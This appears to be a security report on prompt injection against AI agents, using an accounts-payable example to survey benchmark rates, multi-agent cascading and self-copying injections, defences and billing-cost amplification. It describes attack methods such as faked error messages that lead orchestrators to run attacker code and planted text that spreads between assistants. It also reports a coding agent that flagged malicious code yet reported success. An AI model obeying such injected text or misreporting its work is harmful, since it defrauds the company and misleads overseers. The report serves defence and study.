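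Injections through group chat succeeded every time because of a fault in OpenClaw. It passed messages from other chat members to the model with the user role, but marked mail and web pages as tool results. A stranger in the group could therefore give the model instructions with the owner's authority, even from an account whose private messages OpenClaw would reject. A better model would not fix this fault, but labelling group messages correctly might.

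The totals in the last row depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the injected instructions in 18 of the 169 attacks, 15 of them through group chat. It failed once in the 150 attacks by email, document and web note. That last figure is the relevant one for a company whose agents never join group chats, and the first row is more relevant if the agents work mostly in chat.

The program around the model, which developers call the harness, matters beyond chat roles. In DTap, indirect attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time in an agent built with OpenAI's kit and 35.6% of the time in OpenClaw. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower rate to OpenClaw's design. The tuning may also have contributed, because they tuned the attacks on an agent built with OpenAI's kit and the attacks may therefore suit that program better.

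INFUSE replayed 456 attacks that had worked in its own simple agent, this time in Claude Code and Codex, with the same model, job and attack. Of these, 102 (22.4%) worked again. Part of the drop is probably because Claude Code and Codex are better built. But the replayed cases were chosen because they had succeeded once, and a model does not respond the same way every time, so some would also have failed on a second try in the original agent.

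DTap also separates attacks in ordinary content, such as a message or a web page, from attacks in tool descriptions and in skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. With GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's kit, attacks through skills succeeded 83.3% of the time and attacks through ordinary content 22.2%. These figures include tasks in which the user is also hostile, so they don't measure indirect injection alone. But they suggest that agents are more likely to follow injected instructions that arrive in their own tools or skills. The operator of the company-information service, who writes its tool description, is thus better placed to attack an agent than a firm that only has a profile in the service.

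### Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and company figures

INFUSE and LivePI use fixed attacks, which the researchers wrote in advance and did not change when a model resisted them. Real attackers can also use adaptive attacks, which they revise in response to the defences they meet. DTap adapted its attacks to one agent and then used them unchanged on the others.

Human attackers are good at adapting. In a public competition that Nguyen and colleagues cite, participants broke all 13 models and produced more than 8,000 successful attacks across 41 scenarios. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of failed attempts.

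AI companies now publish injection success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The most detailed recent figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces the main comparison, which uses a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The rates for the previous version, Claude Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%.

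Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded more often against other companies' models, at 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% for GPT-5.5. The developer of the best-performing model published this comparison, so it calls for some caution, though an outside firm supplied the benchmark. LivePI, an academic test, also ranked an Anthropic model first.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the company's newer model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol", but that description does not quantify the improvement. A review of Anthropic's September system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, likewise reports that that model has become more resistant to indirect injection. For Google, the independent results above are more informative. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack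 success rates as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 in an earlier Gray Swan test.

Rates also vary within one system card. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a 0% success rate for injections after 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, with extra time to reason, injections succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts. One success rate quoted for a model may therefore come from its best or worst setting.

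Outsiders cannot easily check such figures. Zhao and colleagues point out that one of the standard benchmarks in system cards keeps most of its attacks private, to limit misuse and to stop developers from fitting their models to it. The scores are more meaningful because the attacks are private.

### Repeated attempts

A success rate for one attempt says little about an attacker who can send a hundred emails. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

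1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1% and k is 100, the result is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but the published measurements don't support this. The table compares the formula's predictions with the success rates testers measured within k attempts.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts (k) | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
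| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a screen | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

*Formula results calculated from the published one-attempt rates.*

The measured figure is lower than the formula's every time, and the gap is largest after many attempts, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. If one of 100 scenarios always yields to the attack and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1% after a single attempt and still 1% after 100 attempts in each scenario, although the formula gives 63%. Real tests fall somewhere between that case and full independence, so the formula overstates the risk when difficulty varies in this way.

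The formula can also understate the risk, because it gives every attempt the same chance. An attacker who learns from failures should do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. How much better depends on what the attacker can observe. Someone who mails invoices to a company may never find out why one failed, but an attacker with their own copy of the same agent can practise in private and send only the version that works.

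For a company's own planning, the expected number of successes is often more useful, and calculating it doesn't require assuming that attempts are independent. If a thousand hostile invoices reach the mail reader and each succeeds 0.2% of the time on average, the company should expect two successes, whether the invoices come from one attacker or a thousand. The company can lower that number by reducing the success rate or the number of hostile documents the agent opens, for example by accepting invoices only from registered suppliers.

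The true success rate can be a few percent even when a test measures zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If the true rate were 2.3%, 129 independent scenarios would still produce no success about one time in twenty. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored zero on LivePI's 50 document attacks, where by the same calculation the true rate could be nearly 6%. Zhao and colleagues ran each attack once and list the lack of repeated runs as a limitation.

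### Safeguards during the test

Some published success rates are for a model alone, and others are for a model with safeguards turned on. For Claude Opus 4.6 using a screen, Anthropic's safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which is still more than half.

INFUSE tested several defences on a subset of attacks and jobs in which agents were especially vulnerable. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time. Adding explicit instructions to ignore commands in outside content cut the rate to 14.3%, while two general-purpose safety classifiers reduced it to about 44%. The added instructions also made some models better at their ordinary work and others worse.

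Zhao and colleagues reduced the attack success rate for GPT-5.3-Codex from 27.2% to zero by filtering inputs and checking each tool call against rules before it ran. They wrote seven of the rules for the sensitive resources in their own test, and they say the result does not amount to general protection. They also used a fixed set of attacks, and defences that stop a known set often do worse when attackers adapt.

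### Planted text on the open web

Laboratory tests start with the malicious text already in the agent's path, so they don't measure how often agents encounter such text in ordinary use. Scans of the public web offer some evidence. In April 2026 Google published a study of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025.

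If that pace continued, the number would triple in a year, but two points in time are too few to establish a trend. A percentage rise also doesn't show how high the number was to begin with. The archive covers public web pages, so it leaves out the mail, invoices and shared files an attacker would use to reach an accounts-payable department.

The security company Forcepoint collected ten injection payloads from outside the laboratory. They show that people are planting such text, but ten is far too few to estimate a rate. Zscaler, another security company, reported on sites that use planted text for payment fraud. Zscaler's cases are more worrying for a company whose agents can pay, because the attackers want something the agents have permission to do.

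None of these figures is a count of victims. A web scan detects only planting, the first of an injection's four stages, while the benchmarks test the later stages and assume the text has already been planted. Multiplying a web count by a benchmark rate would not give the number of successful attacks, because most pages with planted text may never reach an agent that has anything worth stealing.

Confirming harm requires evidence from the victim, such as a record of a payment leaving the account or a log of data going out. Such evidence is scarce, and even EchoLeak has no known victims. Incident collections such as OWASP's try to record real cases, but they depend on victims noticing and reporting attacks. Victims are less likely to notice an attack when the agent also finishes the user's task, as GPT-5 often did in INFUSE.

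## How an injection passes from one agent to the next

Benchmarks such as INFUSE measure whether an agent follows planted text that it reads itself. In the accounts-payable system, only the mail reader opens a supplier's invoice, and it cannot pay anyone. A thief therefore needs the planted text to influence the payment agent through the mail reader. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) calls this agent cascading injection, in which a malicious input compromises one agent and the harm spreads to the agents that rely on its output.

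Planted text may pass from agent to agent until one of them acts on it, or it may change which agent or tool the system calls next. The 2026 survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends recording both the path of the content and the sequence of calls, so that an investigator can tell which happened.

### Messages from inside the system

A filter on incoming mail does not check the notes that agents write to one another, even when a note repeats part of a stranger's document. The note may also lose its provenance, the record of where its information came from. For example, the agent that reads mail may process an invoice stating that the supplier has changed banks and save only "new bank account".

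In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers staff questions about an employee database. An orchestrator passes each question to a database agent and can ask a notification agent to send email. The researchers planted an instruction in a text field of a public table. When someone with access to private records asked an ordinary question, the database agent could read the instruction, fetch employees' social security numbers and return them to the orchestrator with a request to email them out. An attack counted as successful only if the right data reached the attacker's address.

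The researchers tested the attack in 3,000 trials on each of five models, all older than the best ones of late 2026. It worked about once every 4 to 9 questions with GPT-4.1 mini, every 9 to 20 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and every 17 to 56 with GPT-4.1. It worked once in 3,000 trials with o4-mini and never with Claude Sonnet 4.

The researchers then tested Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator with GPT-4.1 mini running the agents below it, and the attack worked once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instruction, so the text that reached the orchestrator no longer looked like an attack. With the two models swapped, the attack never worked in four of six settings and worked at most once in 84 questions in the other two. A company with one resistant model and one cheap model should therefore use the resistant one for the agents that read outside text, even though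 the orchestrator may seem more important.

### Delegated permissions

An agent that lacks a permission can often get the same result by asking an agent that has it. The access controls in OMNI-LEAK worked as intended and stopped the database agent from reading private records for employees who had no right to them, so the attacker waited for a question from someone who did. The database agent could not send email and the notification agent could not read the database, but the orchestrator connected them. Each agent would pass Willison's test for data theft on its own, so a team should apply the test to the whole group.

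Adding an orchestrator can also make a system easier to attack. Naik and colleagues compared a database agent working alone with the same agent under an orchestrator, using attacks that tried to copy private data into a public table. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack alone. Under an orchestrator, the attack succeeded once in 78 questions on the smallest database and about once in 500 on the larger ones. For GPT-4.1, the success rate rose from once in 167–250 questions to once in 42–63. Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly more resistant under an orchestrator, so testing agents separately does not predict how the group will behave.

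The security company AppOmni found a similar weakness in Now Assist, ServiceNow's agent platform. The platform's default settings grouped agents into teams and let them discover one another. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* explains that an agent with few privileges could therefore recruit one with more. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker could use this to steal corporate data or change records. AppOmni's Aaron Costello called this "expected behavior" under certain default settings, not a bug in the AI. AppOmni recommends separating agents by duty and having people supervise them.

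Agents can also delegate to agents at other companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent at one organisation sending a request to an agent at another, which accepts such requests by default. A company that has vetted its own agents carefully can still be exposed to such requests.

### Orchestrators that act on reports

An orchestrator chooses the next step partly from what the last agent reported. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the content that agents produce from metadata, such as status reports and error messages, and shows that an attacker can steer a system by faking the metadata. In the simplest case, a user asks the system to open a file whose text imitates an error message claiming that the file must be run before it can be read. The file-reading agent returns this text as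 its result, and the orchestrator asks the code-running agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source toolkits for building multi-agent systems, with four models from 2024 and ten runs of each variant. Malicious web pages led the systems to run the attacker's code in 45% to 64% of attempts, averaged over the models. That range may be too low, because simple averages of the paper's rates for individual models are higher, from about 49% to 77%. Three older injection templates succeeded at most 1% of the time in the same systems, so Triedman and colleagues treat their attack as something other than indirect prompt injection. Under Greshake and colleagues' definition, it is still an indirect injection, with the orchestrator as its target.

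Refusals by individual agents did not reliably stop the attack. In several runs a coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success. The orchestrator received only the report of success and ordered the agent to run the code.

### Text that copies itself

An attack that has to pass through several agents can fail at any of them. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested planting an instruction for each agent to copy the whole instruction into its output, so that it would spread from one agent to the next. They used chains of GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo agents, in which the first agent read an email, PDF or web page and the others planned, summarised and edited.

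In chains where each agent received only part of the message history, the success rate of self-copying text was about 20% lower than in chains where every agent received all of it. Text that did not copy itself often failed to get past the second agent under partial histories. Limiting what each agent receives therefore defends well against simple injections but poorly against self-copying text.

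Lee and Tiwari also simulated groups of up to 50 agents that talked in pairs and saved memories. Each agent recalled the three memories that scored highest for importance, recency and relevance, and a model rated the importance. GPT-4o rated infected text 10 out of 10 when the text manipulated this rating, and 1.94 on average when it didn't. The manipulative text reached all 50 agents in about eleven rounds, while the other text died out after three rounds. A shared memory's ranking method therefore affects how long planted text survives.

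An injection keeps spreading down a chain only if each copy can still infect the next agent, as *Mind Viruses* (2026) points out. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured this on newer models in a harder setting, where each simulated person had a separate assistant with a private memory and the assistants could not message one another. An infected file entered one assistant's memory, the assistant copied the instruction into documents it wrote later, and other people's assistants read those documents. Each infection of a further assistant counts as one hop.

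| Model | At least one hop | At least two hops | At least four hops | Average share of assistants infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 57% | 24% | 38% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78% | 67% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 92% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 93% | 76% | 98% |

*Share of runs that reached each hop, and spread within groups of 3 to 12 assistants.*

In simulations with 30 assistants, the infection reached 60% to 80% of those running GPT-5.6 Luna. The attack in these experiments depended on an online service run by the attacker. Infected assistants sent their new documents to the service, which inserted a fresh copy of the instructions. Without the service, the instructions degraded as assistants summarised and reworded them. A company would block this mechanism by restricting the outside addresses its agents can contact.

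The researchers also tuned the text separately for each model, which took 4,002 trial jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped tuning for Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. By then, the text was reaching a second hop in about a fifth of runs. They expect stronger models to make such attacks more expensive but not impossible.

Clearing an assistant's memory does not end an outbreak, because infected files remain in circulation. In one simulation, a single file caused 22 of 30 infections. Screening each note before an assistant saved it worked better. A classifier that looked for instructions from anyone other than the user flagged every infected memory, along with 4 of 24 harmless ones. The researchers tested the classifier on text from the main attack template, which they had not adapted to evade detection.

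Early signs of such text have appeared outside these experiments. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that self-copying injections had emerged while it trained its models against attacks, and that they had no effect beyond simulated tools. Within 72 hours, other researchers found 506 posts on Moltbook, a social network for agents, that contained injections aimed at AI readers.

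### A planted invoice, crossing by crossing

Suppose a fraudster copies a real supplier's invoice, with a genuine order number and the right amount, but prints a different bank account on it. The fraudster adds a remark that the supplier has changed banks and that the accounts department has already confirmed the new details. The table shows how this claim passes through the accounts-payable system.

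| Crossing | What happens | Check that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mailbox to mail reader | The remark enters the model's context with the rest of the invoice. | Accept invoices only from addresses in the supplier register. |
| 2. Mail reader to shared memory | The mail reader saves the new account and a note that the department confirmed it, without saying that the invoice made this claim. | Save only fixed fields, label each with its source, and leave out remarks. |
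| 3. Research agent to shared memory | The research agent reports that the supplier exists and is trading. The report is true, but the supplier did not send the invoice. | Limit the report to the question asked, and do not count it as proof of who sent the invoice. |
| 4. Checking agent to shared memory | The order number and amount match, so the agent saves the verdict "approved". | Save a separate verdict for each field, with the account marked "not checked". |
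| 5. Shared memory to orchestrator | The orchestrator reads "approved" and starts the payment agent. | Use ordinary code to stop the run if the account differs from the register. |
| 6. Payment agent to drafting tool | The payment agent finds two account numbers and a note confirming the new one, and drafts a transfer to the new one. | Let the tool take account numbers only from the register. |
| 7. Orchestrator to clerk | The summary states that all checks passed. | Use ordinary code to show the clerk both account numbers and the sender's address. |
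| 8. Clerk to bank | The clerk releases the transfer. | Phone the supplier on the number in the register before paying a new account. |

This fraud can work even if every agent follows the company's instructions, because each one does its job with a false fact. A detector that looks for planted commands may therefore find nothing. The checks at crossings 5 and 6 are the most dependable because they compare the invoice with a register that outsiders cannot edit, and neither relies on a model's judgement. The check at crossing 1 fails if the fraudster has taken over the supplier's real mailbox.

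In their list of multi-agent threats, Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar split, in which one agent prepares the inputs for a tool call from untrusted data and another makes the call without the context needed to question those inputs. Asking a person to approve every step is a poor substitute for automatic checks. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a workflow with five agents can turn one operation into five approval requests, and that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading.

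### Fourteen attacks on a six-agent system

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured attacks on a system much like the accounts-payable one. An orchestrator directed five agents that retrieved financial filings, ran calculations, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. The researchers listed 14 attack vectors (routes by which an attacker could influence an agent) and wrote 50 payloads for each. They counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope.

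| Category | Attack vectors and success rates | Category rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, through the user's input | Overriding instructions 22%; imitating system text 18%; redefining the task 16% | 19% |
| Indirect, through tool outputs | Documents 48%; responses from outside software 44%; altered output formats 38%; tool descriptions 42% | 43% |
| Between agents | Instructions in a reply 36%; long replies that crowd out instructions 28%; replies that imitate system text 34%; requests outside the normal chain 26% | 31% |
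| Through the orchestrator | Misrouted tasks 32%; corrupted combined results 28%; preventing the run from ending 24% | 28% |

These rates come from a system whose only defence was instructions in the agents' prompts to reject unauthorised requests. Four of the six agents were vulnerable to at least one attack. Paul and Nandy then added four defences:

- **Message signing.** Each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it. Agents set aside unsigned messages.
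- **Sanitising.** A filter checks the format and length of everything that enters or leaves an agent, and a classifier looks for instructions.
- **Limited tool access.** Infrastructure outside the model blocks tools that an agent's role does not need.
- **Anomaly detection.** A monitor looks for unusual recipients, volumes or sequences of messages.

| Defence | Direct | Tool outputs | Between agents | Orchestrator |
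|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitising | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limited tool access | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

*Attack success rates reported by Paul and Nandy.*

They report that the four defences together cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. However, the combined rates in the last row average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack vectors in each category. The simple average of the first two rates is 4.2%, which may explain the figure. Some rates also do not match the stated number of attempts. Four vectors with 50 payloads each make 200 attempts between agents, and 1.2% of 200 is 2.4 successes, which is not a whole number, so the defence tests must have used some other sample or averaging.

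The result for message signing is the hardest to accept. A signature proves which agent sent a message but not that its content is clean. If a planted invoice misleads the mail reader, the mail reader's note still carries a valid signature. Paul and Nandy credit signing with stopping three of the four attacks between agents. The fourth, long replies that crowd out instructions, succeeded 28% of the time before signing was added. If that rate stayed the same and the other three attacks never succeeded, the category average would be 7%, but Paul and Nandy report 2.8%.

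An earlier test also suggests that knowing the sender does little on its own to stop attacks. Lee and Tiwari labelled each message with the name of the agent that wrote it, and this reduced attack success by only 5%. A provenance record would be more useful if it also named the outside document behind a claim and the receiving agent's tools enforced rules based on the record.

Paul and Nandy placed the sanitising filter at every boundary between agents and gave it a length limit to stop overlong replies, but the success rate of attacks between agents stayed at 31%. Limiting tool access eliminated attempts to use forbidden tools, but attacks through tool outputs still succeeded 34% of the time because an agent can do harm with the tools it is allowed to use, such as when the payment agent drafts a fraudulent transfer.

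The test design also affects both the starting and final success rates. Paul and Nandy ran the attacks on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2024, and reported the highest of the three rates for each vector. This makes the starting rate look worse than a typical model's. They also revised failed payloads until they could get past the prompt instructions, then kept the payloads fixed. The attacks were adapted to the starting system but not to the four defences, so an attacker who studied the defences would probably do better than 4.2%. With 50 attempts per vector, a measured rate of 36% is compatible with a true rate of about 24% to 50%.

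The defences added 225 milliseconds to a workflow that took 4.8 seconds, which is a small delay. False alarms may be a larger problem. The sanitiser's classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of clean content. If it errs independently on each of the 15 messages in a workflow, about 30% of clean runs would have at least one false alarm. The study supports using several kinds of defence together, since each one left at least one category largely untouched. However, its percentages are not reliable estimates for another company's system.

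### Other tests of checks between agents

*ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six multi-agent toolkits with 1,356 cases in which one agent was malicious. The models were also from the GPT-4o generation. Detectors built for ordinary injections did poorly because a compromised agent's messages often looked like normal ones. On programming tasks, hijacking attacks on AutoGen still succeeded more than 90% of the time after a standard detector was added.

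Repeating the user's task to the agents cut hijacking in MetaGPT from 79% to 10%. The same defence raised data theft from 60% to 72%, perhaps because those attacks hid the theft inside the legitimate task. An and colleagues had more success by reducing an agent's working state to what the task needed. This cut hijacking in AutoGen from 93% to 8%, but attacks meant to spoil the work still succeeded 83% of the time.

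CAMEL, another toolkit, had some of the lowest attack rates, but it completed only 14% of programming tasks when no one was attacking it. An and colleagues conclude that it appeared resistant partly because it was unable to carry out instructions of any kind. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar trade-off, in which defences that slowed the spread of malicious instructions also made agents worse at working together.

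Another approach is to judge each tool call against the user's original request and ignore what other agents have said about it. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, tested five language models as judges on 1,081 tool calls. The judges blocked 93.0% to 98.5% of malicious calls caused by injected prompts or poisoned documents. The attackers knew nothing about the judges and did not adapt to them. If one call in a hundred were malicious, fewer than a quarter of the alarms from the best locally run judge would be correct.

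Such a judge would have difficulty detecting the planted invoice, because the clerk asked the system to process invoices and a transfer to the account printed on an invoice is consistent with that request. The judge would need the supplier register to detect that the account was wrong.

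## How metered billing multiplies the cost of one input

The planted invoice in the accounts-payable example cost the manufacturer one fraudulent transfer. An invoice can also cost it money without any transfer, because whoever writes the invoice can affect how much paid work the agents do.

### The cost of a session

A session is one run of an agent, from its first model call to its final answer. Its cost is the sum, over all its calls, of

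input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

plus any fees for tools. OpenAI gives its customers the same formula for a single request, with an extra term for cached input.

Input usually grows fastest, because the program sends the earlier conversation again with every call. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, work out how fast. Suppose the first call contains P tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and the user's question, and each tool result adds T tokens. The first call processes P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and call number N processes P + (N − 1)T. Together, N calls process

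N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2

input tokens. The N·P part is the opening prompt, sent N times. The rest is tool results. The model receives the first result in N − 1 later calls, the next in N − 2, and so on. This part grows with the square of N, so doubling the length of a long session makes it about four times as expensive.

For illustration, suppose input costs $3 per million tokens, the opening prompt is 4,000 tokens and each tool result is 2,000 tokens, and ignore output for now. Ten calls process 130,000 tokens and cost $0.39. A hundred calls process 10.3 million tokens and cost $30.90, so ten times as many calls cost 79 times as much. The first call costs about one cent and the hundredth costs 61 cents.

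OWASP gives similar figures in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications. SC Media quotes OWASP's estimate that a turn costs about $0.001 at the start of a session and about $0.50 by turn 100. If the cost rose steadily, the whole session would cost about $25. Most requests are much shorter than those at the end of such a session. Zhang and colleagues cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, where the average request grew from under 2,000 tokens to a little over 5,400 in the two years to late 2025.

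Some providers store the conversation, so the customer's program sends only the newest message. This reduces network traffic but may not lower the bill. For its live voice and video service, Google Cloud charges again on each turn for everything earlier in the session, until the context reaches its size limit.

### A long document near the start

The formula assumes that every tool result has the same length. An outsider's document can be much longer, and its cost depends on when the agent opens it, because text that arrives after call j is included in all N − j later calls.

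At the illustrative price, a 125,000-token research paper costs about $0.38 if an agent opens it just before its last call. If the agent opens it after the first of a hundred calls, the paper costs about $37, because it is billed on each of the remaining 99 calls.

In accounts payable, the mail reader opens attachments at the start of its run. If it makes four calls, a 125,000-token attachment is included in the last three and costs $1.13. If the mail reader also copied the full text to shared memory, and each of the other four agents read it after the first of its own four calls, the total would be $5.63. Saving only fixed fields there, which is a precaution against the false bank account, would also prevent the extra $4.50.

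### Caching, summarising and the context limit

If cached input costs a tenth of the fresh price, or $0.30 per million tokens, the input for the hundred-call session costs $3.64. Of its 10.3 million tokens, only 202,000 are new when the model receives them, and they cost $0.61. The other 10.1 million are repeats and cost $3.03. The cost still grows quadratically because the number of repeated tokens grows with the square of N.

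Suppose that after every 20 calls the program makes one extra call to replace the accumulated results with a 2,000-token summary. Each block of 20 calls then costs about the same as the one before, so the total cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of calls.

| Method | 10 calls | 100 calls | 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no caching | $0.39 | $30.90 | $121.80 |
| Full history, with caching | $0.10 | $3.64 | $13.27 |
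| Summary every 20 calls, no caching | $0.39 | $7.93 | $16.12 |
| Summary every 20 calls, with caching | $0.10 | $1.36 | $2.75 |

*Illustrative input costs at $3 per million fresh tokens and $0.30 per million cached tokens, without storage surcharges.*

Doubling the session from 100 to 200 calls almost quadruples the cost in the first two rows and roughly doubles it in the last two.

Zhang and colleagues compared three policies for handling an agent's history: keep every tool result, delete the earlier ones, or replace them with short lists of facts that ordinary code extracted. They ran sets of 12 tasks with two providers. On tasks that did not need the full history, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the other two policies. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents completed 2 of 12 with each provider when those results were deleted. With the lists of facts, they completed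 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other.

The saving is much smaller than in the table, probably partly because the researchers' costs include output, which a shorter history does not directly reduce. The lists of facts also suited tasks the researchers designed themselves. A fixed rule may do worse on an invoice dispute where nobody knows in advance which sentence will matter.

The model's context limit caps each call at 922,000 input tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. The illustrative session would reach that limit at its 460th call, having cost $639 without caching or $66 with it. If the program then dropped the oldest results to make room, the total would grow linearly. Each further call would cost about $2.77 even with caching, because dropping old text breaks the match that caching requires and nearly the whole prompt would be billed at the fresh price.

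Larger context limits have weakened this protection. A limit of 200,000 tokens would have stopped the same session after 99 calls and about $30.

The caching discount also depends on timing. Stored text expires after five minutes with Anthropic's cheaper option and after 30 minutes with OpenAI's shorter one. If a tool takes longer than that to respond, the whole history is billed at the fresh price on the next call. The hundredth call of the illustrative session costs less than 7 cents with a cache match and 61 cents without one. The operator of an outside tool can therefore raise the bill by responding slowly.

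### Fan-out, retries and tool fees

Suppose an agent starts five others, and each of those starts five more. Including the first agent, that makes 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 runs. A third level adds 125, for a total of 156. With b branches at each of d levels, the number of runs is

1 + b + b² + … + b^d

If every run makes ten calls and costs $0.39, two levels cost $12.09 and three cost $60.84.

Fan-out is not wasteful in itself, because splitting the work keeps each agent's history short. Two levels of agents make 310 calls between them. A single agent that made all 310 in one context would cost about $291, because each call would include every earlier result.

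The risk is that models often decide how many branches to start based on what they read. If a company profile lists ten related firms where an agent would normally find five, and the agent starts one run per firm, three levels of branching come to 1,111 runs and $433. Forcepoint simulated a similar expansion with a source that kept supplying more topics to research, according to SC Media.

Retries multiply in the same way when they occur at several levels, even if each limit looks modest to the team that set it. If the program that calls a tool makes up to three attempts, the agent tries the whole step up to three times, and the orchestrator starts the agent up to three times, one persistent fault can lead to 27 attempts.

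Providers do not charge for some failures. Google Cloud charges only for requests that succeed, with one exception introduced in November 2026. When a Gemini 4 answer is longer than 32,000 tokens, the customer pays for the tokens it can retrieve even if the request then times out. Anthropic does not charge for a web search that ends in an error. But these rules cover only technical failures. If a tool returns a well-formed message asking the agent to try again later, the model call that reads it has succeeded and the customer pays for it. The message also stays in the history. Ten such retries extend a ten-call session to twenty calls, and if the messages are as long as ordinary results, the cost rises from $0.39 to $1.38.

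Tool fees usually grow in proportion to the number of calls, but providers differ in what they charge for. Google Cloud charges $14 per 1,000 web searches after the first 5,000 in a month, and if one prompt leads to several searches, it bills for each. It does not charge for the input tokens that the search results add, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic charge for both the search and those tokens.

Providers charge for some tools by time. OpenAI rents out containers, isolated environments where an agent can run code, for between $0.03 and $1.92 per 20 minutes depending on memory. If all 156 agents in the three-level example each used the largest size for 20 minutes, the bill would be about $300, nearly five times the cost of their tokens. Anthropic gives each customer 1,550 free hours of code container use a month. It starts charging for a container when a request includes files, even if the model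 never runs any code.

The fee for company queries matters most in the accounts-payable system. Suppose each of the five agents makes four calls on an ordinary invoice. At the illustrative price, the tokens cost $0.42 and the single company query costs $1, for a total of $1.42. Then suppose something in an invoice or a company profile leads the research agent to make a hundred calls, with a paid query after each one except the last. The tokens for all five agents cost about $31 and the queries cost $99, so processing the invoice costs about $130, or about 92 times as much as usual. Caching would reduce the token cost but not the query fees.

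### Current prices

The illustrative price matches the input price of Gemini 4 Neon, Google's November model. The table applies late-2026 list prices to the hundred-call session. OpenAI's newest prices come from its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and the Gemini prices come from Google Cloud.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | 100 calls, no caching | 100 calls, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
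| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $82.40 | $3.64 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $82.40 | $5.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $41.20 | $2.83 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $41.20 | $2.83 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 | $30.90 | $2.12 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $20.60 | $1.41 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $1.03 | $0.12 |

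*Prices in US dollars per million tokens. The last two columns are calculations for input only, without storage surcharges.*

For long sessions, the price of cached input matters more than the headline price. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same prices for fresh input and the same prices for output, but the cached session costs over 50% more with GPT-6.2 Astra. The same session costs $12.12 with GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra.

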